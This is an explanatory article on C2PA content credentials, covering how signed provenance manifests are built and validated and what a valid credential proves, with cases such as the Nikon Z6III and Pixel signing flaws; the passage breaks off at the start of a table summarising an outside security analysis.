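# C2PA Content Credentials: how signed provenance works, what it reveals about creators, and whether it can prove human origin

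## What problem is signed provenance meant to solve?

C2PA is a technical specification for attaching a cryptographically signed record of origin and editing to an image, video, audio recording or document. It is published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, also called C2PA, which technology and media companies founded in 2021. The coalition calls the signed record a content credential or, in technical terms, a manifest. Software that reads one can show, for instance, that a certain model of camera captured a photograph and that someone later cropped it in a certain program. Some cameras from Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony can write these records, according to IPTC (2026), a technical standards body for the news industry, and OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft embed them in the output of their AI image generators.

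Viewers need such a record because they can no longer tell from an image's appearance whether a camera captured it or a model generated it. A realistic picture of a flooded street in a news feed could have come from either. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) describe photorealistic AI images as ever easier to produce and harder to tell apart from photographs. They also expect most media to become a mixture of captured and synthetic material, which would make this harder for viewers. In October 2026, the British government gave much the same reason in Government Communications' *Content Credentials* for trialling the technology on official content.

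### Four questions about one picture

A viewer who wonders whether the flood photograph is "real" could be asking whether anyone has altered the file, whether a camera captured it, whether a person made it, or whether what it shows is true. People often treat these questions as one because the answers tend to agree for an ordinary snapshot, but they can easily differ.

A file is altered if it differs from an earlier version of itself. An AI-generated image of a flood is unaltered if nobody has edited it since the model produced it. A news photograph that an editor brightened and cropped may still show exactly what happened, even though it has been altered.

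Camera origin means that a physical sensor captured the image. It does not require a person's involvement, since a doorbell camera can record rising water on its own. It also does not rule out AI, because a camera can photograph an AI-generated image on a screen. Sam Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls such recapture a common attack that makers of specialist camera apps have had to screen for.

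Human origin is different again. An illustrator who paints a flood on a tablet has made the picture, and no camera took part.

A separate question is whether the post is true. Even if the photograph is unaltered and a person took it with a real camera, viewers can be deceived if it shows a street that flooded seven years ago in another country and someone has posted it under the name of their own town.

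C2PA addresses these four matters to very different degrees. Software can check whether a file has changed since signing. Camera origin is recorded as a statement by the signer, normally the device or program, and a viewer's software can confirm who made the statement but not that it was correct. C2PA's *FAQs* explain that the core specification does not attribute work to people. C2PA data does include labels such as "Human-edited media", one of the examples in the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, but these are also signers' statements. C2PA states that provenance alone cannot tell anyone whether content is accurate or factual.

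C2PA defines authenticity as a set of facts about content that software can verify cryptographically as free from tampering. By that definition, an AI-generated image of a flood with an intact credential is authentic, though most people would not call it that.

### Metadata, hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

Five ideas carry the rest of the subject, and none needs more than school arithmetic.

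Metadata is information about a file that travels inside it or alongside it. The flood photograph might carry the camera model, the time and the coordinates of the street. Cameras have long written such details in the Exif format, and picture desks add captions and credits in a format that IPTC maintains. Young and colleagues note that anyone can edit unsigned metadata, so a file dated yesterday may be years old.

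A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file's contents. C2PA uses a standard formula, SHA-256, whose result is always 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and the rest of the string is different too. Changing one pixel of a photograph also changes the whole hash. There are 2^256 possible results, a number with 78 digits, and C2PA considers the chance of a second file matching, by accident or by design, to be practically nil.

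But a hash alone is not enough to reveal tampering, because a forger who alters the photograph can compute a new hash and replace the old one.

Cryptographic keys solve this problem. A signer has two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The scheme works only if it is impractical to work out the private key from the public one. A camera can store its private key in a protected chip and attach the public key to every picture it takes.

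A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from the hash and the private key, and that anyone can check with the public key. A toy version of RSA, one of the older signature schemes, shows the mechanism. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, and the private key 7. Suppose the photograph's hash is the number 4. The camera then:

- raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384;
- divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature.

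The viewer's software raises 16 to the power of 3 to get 4,096, then divides by 33, leaving a remainder of 4. That matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone edits the photograph so that its hash becomes 5, the check still yields 4 and fails, and a forger who does not have the 7 cannot produce a valid signature for 5. With numbers this small, anyone could recover the 7 by factoring 33 into 3 times 11. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and the scheme's security depends on how hard those are to factor.

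A valid signature shows that the holder of some private key signed the file, but not who that holder is. A forger can generate a new key pair and label it with the name of a famous camera maker, and the signature will still pass the mathematical check.

A certificate is a signed statement from an authority that a given public key belongs to a given signer. Web browsers also rely on certificates. When a customer opens a bank's site, the browser checks that an authority it recognises has vouched for the link between the site's key and the bank's web address. C2PA (2025) uses the same certificate format as browsers and signed PDF documents, but keeps its own list of acceptable authorities. The viewer therefore has to trust the signer and the authority behind it instead of the picture itself.

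### Provenance, watermarking and detection

Signed provenance is one of three broad approaches to the flood photograph, and public discussion often confuses them. A signer attaches a statement to the file, and anyone can check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. Its weakness is that the record is stored alongside the content and can be separated from it.

Watermarking hides a signal in the pixels or sound itself. The signal can survive cropping or a screenshot, but detection is statistical, and IPTC warns that software can miss a watermark or report one that isn't there.

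Detection works without cooperation from whoever made the picture. Software examines the picture for traces of machine generation, such as inconsistent noise, and estimates whether a machine made it.

C2PA does not try to detect AI-generated images. If the flood picture came from a generator that attached no credential, a validator (the software that checks manifests) will find no manifest, but that doesn't show the picture came from a camera. Signed provenance can be combined with watermarking. Google, for example, puts both C2PA data and its own watermark, SynthID, into images from its Gemini model. A watermark can also be used to find a manifest that has been separated from its file.

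### From disputed footage to an industry standard

The first tools of this kind were built because people were dismissing real footage as fake, which is almost the reverse of today's worry. Gregory, who worked on them at WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, traces them to around 2011, when more and more people were claiming that genuine footage from places like Syria was false. In late 2013, WITNESS and the Guardian Project, which develops mobile software for activists, released an app named InformaCam. According to the Guardian Project's *CameraV app and the InformaCam System*, the app added place, time and other metadata to each picture, signed the result, encrypted it and sent it to a trusted party with a secure server. The aim was to produce footage that a court might admit as evidence.

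In *Combating “Fake News” With a Smartphone “Proof Mode”*, the Guardian Project's announcement of ProofMode, n8fr8 (2017) conceded that its predecessor was complex, used a novel data format, and relied on people remembering to open a special app in a moment of crisis. ProofMode took up less than three megabytes and ran in the background. When the user took a photograph, it computed a SHA-256 hash, recorded sensor data such as location and nearby networks, and signed the material with a key the app had generated itself. It stored the proof in a separate file, left the original picture unchanged, and required no account or lasting identity.

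Metadata, hashes, keys and signatures were all in place by 2017, but only lawyers, journalists and human rights groups with some technical skill were expected to read the proofs. Ordinary people looking at a news feed had no way to benefit from them.

Deepfakes widened interest in capture tools. By the time WITNESS published *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), a study based on 21 interviews, people were promoting these tools as an answer to synthetic media in general. They reasoned that if nobody can detect a fake, one can at least authenticate genuine media at capture. A later section examines whether that reasoning holds up.

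Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in 2019 to let creators claim authorship and audiences see a work's history. The New York Times and Twitter were among its early participants. Microsoft and the BBC led Project Origin, a parallel effort focused on news, which attached signals to news items so that readers could check their integrity. On 22 February 2021 Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a company that makes software for verified photography, announced C2PA, a coalition to merge the two efforts' technical work into a single open standard. C2PA (2021) said the coalition's purpose was to counter disinformation, misinformation and online content fraud. The first full version of the specification was published in January 2022.

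The older names are still in use, which confuses newcomers. The CAI continues as a community that promotes the standard and publishes free software for it. A committee at IPTC has carried on Project Origin's work with news organisations, and ProofMode now writes C2PA data.

### Who steers C2PA, and what it says it is for

A steering committee of member companies governs the coalition. In July 2026 IPTC listed ten of them: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic. TikTok joined later that month, according to a C2PA (2026) statement that also named Clement Wolf as chair. Intel's position is unclear because a C2PA online glossary still includes it but IPTC's list does not. Arm, another founder, is in neither. More than 400 other organisations are ordinary members.

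The committee's membership has changed considerably since it started. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon all joined during 2024, according to the dates in C2PA's *News*. Companies that build generative AI models now hold more than half the seats, and Sony is the only traditional camera maker. The stated problem has also changed. According to the coalition's current FAQs, people want to identify content that AI generated or edited, or content that has stayed essentially unaltered since a camera captured it. Some implementers and policy analysts have told the World Privacy Forum, or written elsewhere, that the framework's goals have expanded to cover more and more problems.

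The same format can label AI-generated media and record that media came from a camera. The AI label depends on the company running the generator choosing to add it, and anyone who wants to deceive will look for a generator that doesn't. A camera record can be trusted only while the camera's key stays secret and the device signs only what its sensor captured.

C2PA aims for worldwide, opt-in use of provenance. Under its guiding principles, producers can make verifiable statements about whatever they wish to disclose of how they made something, and the specification may not require anyone's identity. The coalition says that credentials are "not a cure-all for misinformation", do not restrict copying, and involve no judgement on whether the information in them is true. A validator reports that a manifest is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it is "trusted", which means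 that the signer is associated with a known trust list, not that the picture should be believed.

C2PA says it does not intend to create a two-tier world in which people trust unmarked files less, but it answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials. IPTC, whose members are among the technology's keenest adopters, openly hopes that a missing credential will one day be enough to signal that content might not be trustworthy. WITNESS warned about this in 2019, before C2PA existed. If every picture is expected to carry a credential, some people will be unable to produce one safely, including human rights defenders already under surveillance, for whom the first of these tools were built.

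## How is a content credential made, attached and checked?

When a program changes a file that already has a content credential, it adds one of its own and normally keeps the earlier ones. Suppose a press photographer takes the flood photograph with a camera that signs its pictures. A picture editor crops it in one program and then uses a generative AI tool to remove a bystander, an edit that many newsrooms would forbid. A newspaper publishes the result. By then the camera, the cropping program, the AI tool and the newspaper's publishing software have each signed a manifest, and a reader's validator has to process all four.

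Version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification, from December 2025, sets the rules for each of these steps. Version 2.4 followed in April 2026 and may differ in some details. imgkey's *specifications index*, an unofficial guide to image-provenance standards, lists version 2.4 as current.

### The camera's manifest

The camera starts with the assertions. In C2PA's example of a signed photograph, one assertion holds the camera's details and GPS location, another a thumbnail, and another the hashes that tie the manifest to the picture. Current rules also require an assertion that lists the actions a person or program has performed on the file. For a new photograph, the list needs only one entry, "created", with a label for the kind of source the picture came from.

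Next the camera builds the claim, which is essentially a list of the assertions with a hash of each one. The claim also names the hardware or software that made it. The camera then signs only the claim, but the hashes extend the protection to the assertions. If someone changes the GPS location, the hash of that assertion no longer matches the one in the claim. If they also replace the hash in the claim, the signature fails. One of the assertions contains a hash of the picture file, so the pixels are protected in the same way.

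The signature works the same way as the toy example with 33, 3 and 7, but C2PA requires RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits, and 33 has only six. Signers can instead use one of two elliptic-curve schemes, which need much shorter keys.

A manifest's claim lists "created" assertions, which C2PA attributes to the signer, separately from "gathered" assertions, which came from elsewhere in the workflow. A caption that a photographer types into the camera is a gathered assertion. The camera's signature protects the caption from later changes, but C2PA does not attribute the caption to the camera.

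Coordinates in the ordinary Exif metadata are in neither group. The hard binding may protect them from changes, but C2PA holds the signer responsible for their accuracy only if the camera also copies them into a created assertion.

The camera packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest with its own random identifier. It puts the manifest in a container called the manifest store, which it embeds in a segment of the JPEG that ordinary image viewers skip. As with the certificate format, C2PA took the data encoding and the container from existing standards so that companies could add credentials to the systems they already had. Some older image formats, such as BMP, can't hold embedded data of this kind, so the store has to be kept in a separate file or on a server.

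### Hashing around the manifest

To create the hard binding, the camera hashes the file and writes the hash into the same file. Adding the hash would change the result, so the camera leaves a gap for it and excludes that gap from the calculation.

Suppose the JPEG is 8,000,000 bytes long and the manifest store takes up 60,000 of them, starting after the first 1,000. The camera hashes the first 1,000 bytes and the last 7,939,000, and skips the 60,000 in between. It records where the gap begins and how long it is, so a validator can skip the same bytes. The exact size of the signature can't be known in advance, so the camera reserves more space than it needs (C2PA recommends starting with 25 kilobytes of padding) and fills in the real values at the end.

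Anyone can change a byte in a gap without changing the hash. C2PA therefore prefers a single gap, and a validator must reject the manifest if the gap around the store contains anything except manifest data and permitted padding.

Since version 2.2, the rules have also explicitly allowed signers to exclude the sections of a file that hold ordinary metadata from the hash. This lets a picture desk correct a caption without breaking the credential, but it also lets anyone else change the caption or the date. The validator reports the exclusion with an informational code rather than a failure, and an app may or may not show that code to the reader. C2PA advises signers to include the metadata in the hash where they can.

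For JPEG, PNG and several other formats, C2PA now recommends a stricter method. The signer lists every segment of the file by name, in order, and hashes the segments individually or in groups. If a validator finds a segment that is not on the list, it rejects the manifest. Large videos can use a tree of hashes, which lets a player check each piece as it arrives instead of waiting for the whole file.

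### Proving when the camera signed

Certificates expire, so a validator has to check whether the camera's certificate was still in date when the camera signed. The camera's clock is weak evidence of the signing time because the owner can change it.

C2PA addresses this with a trusted time-stamp. If the camera is online, it hashes its finished signature and sends the hash to an independent service called a time-stamping authority. The authority adds the current time, signs the result and sends it back, without ever receiving the photograph. The camera stores the time-stamp alongside its signature.

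Suppose the photographer took the picture in November 2026, the camera's certificate expires at the end of 2027, and a historian opens the file in 2030. With a time-stamp, the validator compares the certificate's dates with November 2026 and accepts the signature. Without one, it has to use the 2030 date, and the manifest fails even though the picture hasn't been altered. A time-stamp also keeps the signature valid if the authority later revokes the certificate, as long as the revocation took effect after the stamped time.

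The time stamp proves that the signature existed by a certain moment, not when the picture was taken. Many cameras are offline when they take a picture, and since version 2.1 another program has been able to obtain the stamp later and add it to the file. If the photographer shoots the flood on Monday and the picture is stamped when it is uploaded on Wednesday, the record can prove only that the camera had signed it by Wednesday. A camera may include its own clock reading as a "claimed" time, but validators must not use it to check whether a certificate had expired.

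### Cropping makes the photograph an ingredient

When the picture editor opens the file, the editing program treats the photograph as an ingredient, C2PA's term for an existing work that goes into a new one. The program must first run the full set of validation checks on the camera's manifest. It writes the results into an ingredient assertion, along with hashes that identify the camera's manifest and signature.

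After the crop, the program writes its own manifest. An ingredient assertion marks the original photograph as the parent of the new picture. The list of actions begins with "opened", which points to that ingredient, followed by "cropped". If the editor had pasted in part of a second photograph, that photograph would be marked as a component. The program hashes the cropped file, signs a new claim with its own key, and copies the camera's manifest unchanged into the new manifest store.

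Once the picture is cropped, the file no longer contains the bytes that the camera's hash covers. A validator can still confirm that the camera signed the old manifest and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't use the old hash to confirm that the cropped picture came from the photograph the camera signed. For that, the reader depends on the editing program, which could compare the hash with the original file when it opened the file. Each further edit adds another program that has to work properly.

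The thumbnail in the camera's manifest helps a little because a person can compare it with the larger image on the screen, but they have to judge the match by eye.

The list of actions may also have gaps. Version 2.3 recommends, but does not require, that each list include a statement on whether it covers every action. If the photograph had come from a camera that doesn't sign, the editing program could still have listed it as an ingredient, and validators would report its provenance as unknown.

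### Removing the bystander

The picture editor now opens the cropped photograph in the generative tool, which repeats the process. The tool checks what it received, makes the cropped version the parent of its own output, and adds a third manifest with a new hash. This time, the list of actions includes a new element.

From version 1.2 onward, an action can include a digital source type, a label for how the content was made. Most of these labels come from a vocabulary that IPTC maintains. The camera labelled its "created" action `digitalCapture`, which means a digital device recorded the content from real life. A picture generated by a model from a written prompt would have `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` instead. When the tool removes the bystander, it records an edit labelled `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`, which covers existing media altered with generative AI. The tool can also name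 the AI model and mark the part of the image that changed.

C2PA also has a "removed" action, but it refers to taking out a component that an earlier program had placed in the work. The bystander's image was part of the original capture rather than an added component, so the tool has to record an ordinary edit.

Each source type describes the action it accompanies, so the published file will contain two, one for the capture from real life and one for the later edit with generative AI. An app has to read the whole chain to describe the file fairly, because showing only the first label would hide the AI edit, and showing only the latest could make a largely genuine photograph look like an AI picture.

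C2PA has made these fields more important over time. In *Content Credentials & the C2PA*, a 2024 presentation to a media group at the web standards body W3C, Parsons and Rosenthol said version 2.1 would tie actions to source types and require every new manifest to start with either "created" or "opened". Without one of these actions, a reader can't tell whether the program made the work from nothing or started with an existing file.

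A validator checks that the "created" or "opened" entry is in the right place, but it does not examine the pixels to see whether the source type is true. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Changelog* (2026) for its free signing tool lists an option, added in May 2026, that lets people choose a source type when they sign a file as an original creation. This is sensible because someone has to supply the label, but it also makes `digitalCapture` only as reliable as the hardware or software that wrote it. A camera that applies the label automatically gives better evidence than a general-purpose tool that accepts whichever label the user enters.

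### Publication and redaction

The newspaper's publishing system doesn't change the picture, but the newspaper may want to remove some information from the picture's record. The camera's thumbnail still shows the bystander, and so would a thumbnail in the editing program's manifest. The GPS coordinates show where the photographer was standing.

C2PA lets a later signer redact assertions from the manifests of ingredients. The publishing system deletes the two thumbnails and the location, or overwrites their contents with zeros, and lists the redacted assertions in its own claim. Each entry includes the missing assertion's name, so a reader can tell that a thumbnail was removed but can't see it. Nobody may redact a hard binding or a list of actions, so the newspaper can hide the bystander but not the AI edit. However, redacting the thumbnails removes the reader's easiest way to compare the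 published picture with the earlier versions.

The publishing system records all this in an update manifest, which is used when the content stays the same. An update manifest has no hard binding and allows only four actions: opening, publishing, redacting and editing metadata. It has exactly one parent, here the version from the generative tool. The manifest store may now be a different length, so the validator skips however many bytes the store currently takes up. The bytes outside the store are unchanged, so the generative tool's hash still matches.

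News websites often resize pictures, which changes the content, so the publishing system has to write a full manifest with a new hash. If it left the old manifest, validators would report a mismatch.

### What the reader's validator does

C2PA does not require validators to run the checks in a fixed order, but some checks depend on others, so there is a natural sequence.

The validator first looks for a manifest store inside the file. If it finds none, it can check where a website might have put a link to one, or look for a file with the same name and the ending `.c2pa`. If a JPEG contains two stores, the validator treats it as having none. The last manifest in the store is the active one, and only it describes the file in its present form. In this case, it is the newspaper's update manifest.

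The validator then finds the claim, of which there must be exactly one, and examines the signature. The signature includes the signer's certificate and any intermediate ones, each issued by the next authority up. The validator tries to follow this chain to an authority on one of its trust lists. Before checking the certificates' dates, it must check the time-stamp, whose own certificate must lead to an authority on a separate list for time-stamping services. If the time-stamp is faulty, the validator ignores it and uses the current date. It also uses the signer's public key to check the signature against the claim.

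Checking whether a certificate has been revoked is harder. The signer can include a recent statement from the certificate authority that the certificate had not been revoked. If that statement is missing, a validator may query the authority online, but an observer could learn from the query which picture someone is looking at, so C2PA made the query optional. Skipping it protects the user's privacy, but the validator may miss a recent revocation.

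The validator next hashes each assertion and compares the result with the hash in the claim. It rejects the manifest if a listed assertion is missing or if the manifest contains one that the claim doesn't list. It also applies the rules for each type of manifest, such as requiring exactly one hard binding in a full manifest and none in an update manifest.

The validator needs a hard binding to check the picture itself. The newspaper's manifest lacks one, so the validator follows the link to the parent and uses the generative tool's hash.

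Last, the validator works back through the ingredients, from the newspaper's manifest to the generative tool's, then the editing program's and finally the camera's. For an unredacted earlier manifest, it may take a shortcut by hashing the whole manifest and comparing the result with the hash that the next program recorded. C2PA describes this shortcut as suitable if the validator trusts the results that the earlier program reported. Redaction changes a manifest's hash, so the shortcut fails for the redacted manifests from the camera and editing program. For those, the validator checks the signature, time-stamp and remaining assertions in full, and confirms that the redacted assertions are empty or gone.

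### Well-formed, valid and trusted

Version 2.1 introduced clear definitions of three states that a manifest can reach, each of which includes the one before.

- A *well-formed* manifest follows the rules of the format. It has the right assertions for its type, and its assertions and ingredients pass their checks.
- A *valid* manifest also has a signature that matches the claim, from a certificate that was in date and that the validator has not found to be revoked.
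- A *trusted* manifest is valid, and its certificate leads to an authority on one of the validator's trust lists.

C2PA rates the file separately from its manifest, calling it a valid asset if the parts that the hash covers have not changed and the active manifest is valid or trusted. A manifest from an unknown signer and the file it describes could therefore both count as valid.

C2PA's text is not quite consistent about signers whose certificates don't lead to a listed authority. Its definition of a valid manifest allows them, but its step-by-step instructions require a validator to reject their claims. A reader who sees "valid" without "trusted" should assume only that the record is intact.

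Suppose someone now changes a single byte of the published file. The outcome depends on where that byte is.

| Location of the changed byte | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| The pixels | The picture no longer matches the hash in the generative tool's manifest, so it is not a valid asset |
| The generative tool's list of actions | The list no longer matches its hash in that tool's claim |
| The newspaper's claim | The newspaper's signature fails |
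| The camera's remaining assertions | The camera's manifest fails, and the failure counts against the published one |
| Metadata that the signer left out of the hash | Nothing fails, though the validator notes that the signer excluded extra bytes |

A failed hash does not show how much of the picture changed, or why. The error is the same whether someone slightly brightened one pixel, replaced a face, or sent the picture through a messaging service that recompressed the file and kept the old manifest. The validator might also have found the wrong manifest for the picture. Soft bindings exist partly to match altered copies with their manifests.

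The reader may see none of this detail, because C2PA advises apps not to display information from a manifest or file that isn't valid. An app that displays it anyway must warn that the data isn't valid and that nobody should attribute it to the signer. If the app shows nothing, a tampered-with picture may look just like one that never had a credential.

When the checks succeed, C2PA suggests four levels of detail for displaying credentials: a small mark that shows they are present, a summary, a fuller history, and a forensic view with every signature. Apps don't have to follow this guidance, so two apps may describe the same flood photograph quite differently.

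### Who gets a certificate, and which ones count

To obtain a certificate, the camera maker generates a key pair, preferably inside the camera's protected chip, and sends the public key to a certificate authority. The private key stays where it was generated. The authority checks the applicant and returns a certificate that links the public key to a name, such as that of the manufacturer or the camera model. A photographer's pictures are easier to link together if each camera has its own certificate than if several cameras share one.

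C2PA lets the holder sign manifests with the certificate but not issue certificates to anyone else. Since version 2.2, certificates meant for signing C2PA claims have had a special marker, and the official trust list applies only to certificates with that marker. So a company can't sign photographs with its website's certificate and expect validators to treat them as trusted.

The trust list names certificate authorities, not individual cameras, photographers or newspapers. Validators can therefore recognise signatures from a new camera model without an update if its certificate comes from an authority already on the list. By adding or dropping an authority, the coalition can change the standing of every signer that holds one of that authority's certificates.

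C2PA does not fully control which signers are trusted, however. Every validator must include the official list, but it may add others and should let users do the same. IPTC, for instance, runs a list for news publishers. Users can also keep a private address book of signers they know, which must be empty when the software is installed. So the newspaper's manifest could be trusted in one app and only valid in another, even though the file is identical. Version 2.3 lets a program record which trust list it used to check an ingredient, which makes such disagreements easier to explain.

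Version 2.0 introduced the idea of an official list in January 2024 and restricted it to certificates for hardware and software. It also removed the parts of the format that had named people, and identity assertions from a separate group now name them instead. While the official list was being set up, the CAI's public checking site and other early validators used an interim one.

The official list that replaced the interim one came with a programme that tests products against the standard. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* presents the programme's launch as a critical layer of trust and accountability. Authorities on the official list issue certificates to products that have passed. The interim list closed to new entries at the start of 2026, and its existing certificates remain only as a legacy set until they expire.

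The change could affect old photographs. If a camera signed the flood picture with a certificate from the interim list, a validator that uses only the official list will not report the manifest as trusted, even though the signature still matches. C2PA's rules say a validator can instead keep an old authority but give it an end date. The validator then still trusts signatures with a trusted time-stamp from before that date, but not later ones. This doesn't help a photograph without a time-stamp, because the validator has to judge it by the current date.

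### What recent versions changed

Version 2.1, from September 2024, mainly addressed security. C2PA said it had dealt with every publicly disclosed vulnerability, and the new version made ingredient validation compulsory. Version 2.2, from May 2025, extended the format to files with several parts, such as Android photos that include a short video.

According to C2PA, version 2.3 extended credentials to live video, plain text documents and some additional audio and video formats. In plain text, the manifest is a run of invisible Unicode characters. If someone copies only part of the text, the manifest no longer matches and the validator must reject it. Version 2.3 also added more specific actions, so a program can now record a proportional resize or added markup as its own type of action.

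These changes reach readers slowly because manifests and validators of different ages coexist. C2PA tells programs to stop writing retired features but asks validators to keep reading them. However, a validator has to support only one version of the specification. It may ignore features from versions it doesn't support and process the rest of the manifest. A manifest can record which version its signer followed, but this is optional, and validators may ignore it.

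## What does a valid credential prove, and where has it failed?

A valid credential proves that someone with access to a particular private key signed a set of assertions, and that neither the assertions nor the protected parts of the file have changed since. It does not prove that the assertions are true. If the camera labelled the flood photograph `digitalCapture`, a validator can confirm that the camera's key signed that label and that nobody has altered it, but not what was in front of the lens or whether the picture came through a lens.

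A valid credential is still worth something, because a forger can't change a face in a newspaper's signed photograph and keep the newspaper's signature valid. In its security guidance, C2PA promises that validation will reveal changes to a claim or its assertions, and any attempt to attach an existing embedded manifest to a different file. This assumes that attackers don't have the signing keys, though C2PA expects attackers to try to get them.

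Everything beyond that depends on the signer. A company could sell an editing program that leaves AI edits out of its list of actions. A camera's satellite receiver could pick up a false position, and the camera would then sign the wrong street name. An outsider could make an honest company's device sign something it shouldn't. In all of these cases, the hashes match and the signature passes. Both checks also pass when every assertion is true but the photographer staged the scene by paying people to wade through the water.

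Most people who build or explain these tools say that a valid credential doesn't by itself show that content can be trusted. The documentation for *encypher-c2pa 1.0.0*, a validator from 2026, says that the default check proves integrity but doesn't establish whether the signer should be trusted. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) explains that the content credentials Google added to its Messages app show a file's history, but not whether the file is real or fake. Young and colleagues write that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer, which is normally a device or a program.

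### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware for its Z6III mirrorless camera. Owners could then request a certificate through the company's online service and load it onto the camera, which would attach C2PA manifests to its pictures. Nikon said it wanted to protect people and businesses from the effects of falsified images.

Within about a week, a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a flaw in one of the camera's shooting functions that let a camera with a certificate sign a picture it hadn't taken. His first example was a picture from a second Z6III that had no certificate. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service, which supplies the certificates. Nikon Rumors published the company's notice the next day in *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

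The suspension kept new users from installing certificates, but a camera that already had one kept signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Over the following two weeks, Horshack got his Z6III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug in a pilot's uniform flying a jet, and an online validator accepted it.

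Anyone can point a signing camera at a screen, and the resulting record is true in a narrow sense, because the sensor did capture what the file shows. In the pug case, however, the signed file was a direct digital copy of the AI image, so the credential recorded a capture that never happened. Nobody had stolen a key or broken a signature. C2PA's security guidance lists this general type of attack, in which someone gets a camera to sign data that its sensor did not supply.

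Around 19 September Nikon emailed the service's registered users. In the email, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, the company said it would invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. It told users that the credentials on pictures they had already taken were no longer valid and could not be used as proof of provenance.

This hurt honest photographers as much as forgers. A signature normally remains valid after revocation if a trusted time-stamp shows it was made before the revocation took effect. But the flaw had been in the firmware since the first day, so Nikon had no earlier period it could vouch for. A validator could not use the certificates to distinguish a real photograph of a bird from the pug image.

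Revocation also had less effect than Nikon suggested in its email. PetaPixel reported that the available validators did not check for it by default. When Horshack forced the check, his forgeries failed validation. Nikon could not change that default because other people maintain those tools. Horshack said he thought Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the developers of c2patool, a widely used free validator, to turn the check on by default.

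Validators still gave conflicting results for the AI image in 2026. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) that Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid while another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither showed the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate, though both were on C2PA's list of conforming products.

Photographers can also be unaware that a certificate has been revoked. According to the camera's manual, a Nikon owner who revokes a certificate online but doesn't reconnect the camera will still see it displayed as valid. Someone could spend a week in the field taking pictures without realizing that the credentials are no longer valid.

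### The conformance programme

C2PA's main defence against unreliable signers is its conformance programme, which opened in June 2025, according to the World Privacy Forum. Companies submit products that create or check credentials, and C2PA lists the ones it accepts in a public register. The blogger Goedecke counted only 26 certificates on the official trust list in mid-2026.

The programme gives each signing product an assurance level based on how well it protects its key and the process that leads up to the signature. A desktop program runs on a computer whose owner can change almost anything, so its signature is weaker evidence than one from a phone with a dedicated security chip. According to Young and colleagues, the programme has defined and enforced these levels for signing certificates since version 2.3 of the specification, and a device that signs offline can get a certificate that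 matches its actual security. Platforms could use the levels to tell users how far to trust a record.

A high assurance level makes only some of a valid credential's assertions more likely to be true. It makes it more likely that a file labelled as a camera capture came from a sensor, and that the program listed the edits it made. It doesn't make it less likely that the photographer staged the scene or that somebody later posted the picture with the wrong date.

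A manifest can count as trusted whatever the product's security level, and viewers may not see that level at all. Young and colleagues say that how to display the difference still needs to be worked out. They also think nobody can have high confidence in a record added by a conventional offline device, such as an ordinary camera. They say such devices need a secure enclave, a protected area of hardware that the rest of the system can't tamper with. They urge C2PA to make sure that certificates accurately represent a product's security, and to update trust lists after incidents.

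Google's Pixel Camera app was an early test of the system. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced for Google that the app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest C2PA had defined, and that only Android could then support a mobile app at that level. The Pixel 10 was the first Pixel phone to attach credentials to every picture its camera app took. Red Hot Cyber's *Google fights misinformation* (2025) describes the safeguards, which include signing keys held in hardware and checks on both the device and the app.

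In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that this top-rated implementation would sign an AI-generated image. A public validator then presented the image as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. Buchanan had reported the underlying weaknesses to the companies concerned at least 90 days earlier. Google does not appear to have replied publicly, but on the day of publication it seems to have removed the "captured with a camera" label from a forged video that Buchanan had uploaded to YouTube.

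Removing the label from one video does not affect other files forged the same way. A rating describes how hard a product should be to subvert, but if someone subverts it anyway, its signatures look the same as before. C2PA must then do what Nikon did: revoke certificates and rely on validators to detect the revocation.

### An outside security analysis

Golaszewski and colleagues doubt that validators can do this reliably. They describe their study, first posted in April 2026 and revised in June, as the first comprehensive, independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). The team also includes Neal Krawetz, who runs the forensics company Hacker Factor and has published evaluations of C2PA since 2021, and Edward Zieglar of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Zieglar's involvement makes the verdict more striking,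 because the NSA and partner agencies issued largely favourable guidance on content credentials in January 2025.

The researchers examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. They also modelled C2PA's core protocols mathematically and analysed them with a program called the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer. Such models assume that the cryptography can't be broken but that an attacker controls all communication between the parties, and so can intercept, delete and recombine messages. The program starts from one party's view, such as that of a validator that has just accepted the flood photograph, and works out every essentially different sequence of events that could have led there. The camera and the validator are certain to agree on which assertions the camera signed unless an attacker's substitute appears in at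 least one of those sequences.

Golaszewski and colleagues measured C2PA against five goals. They took two from the specification and added three they consider essential for any such system.

| Goal | What conforming validators should do | Origin of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Detect tampering with the credential | C2PA |
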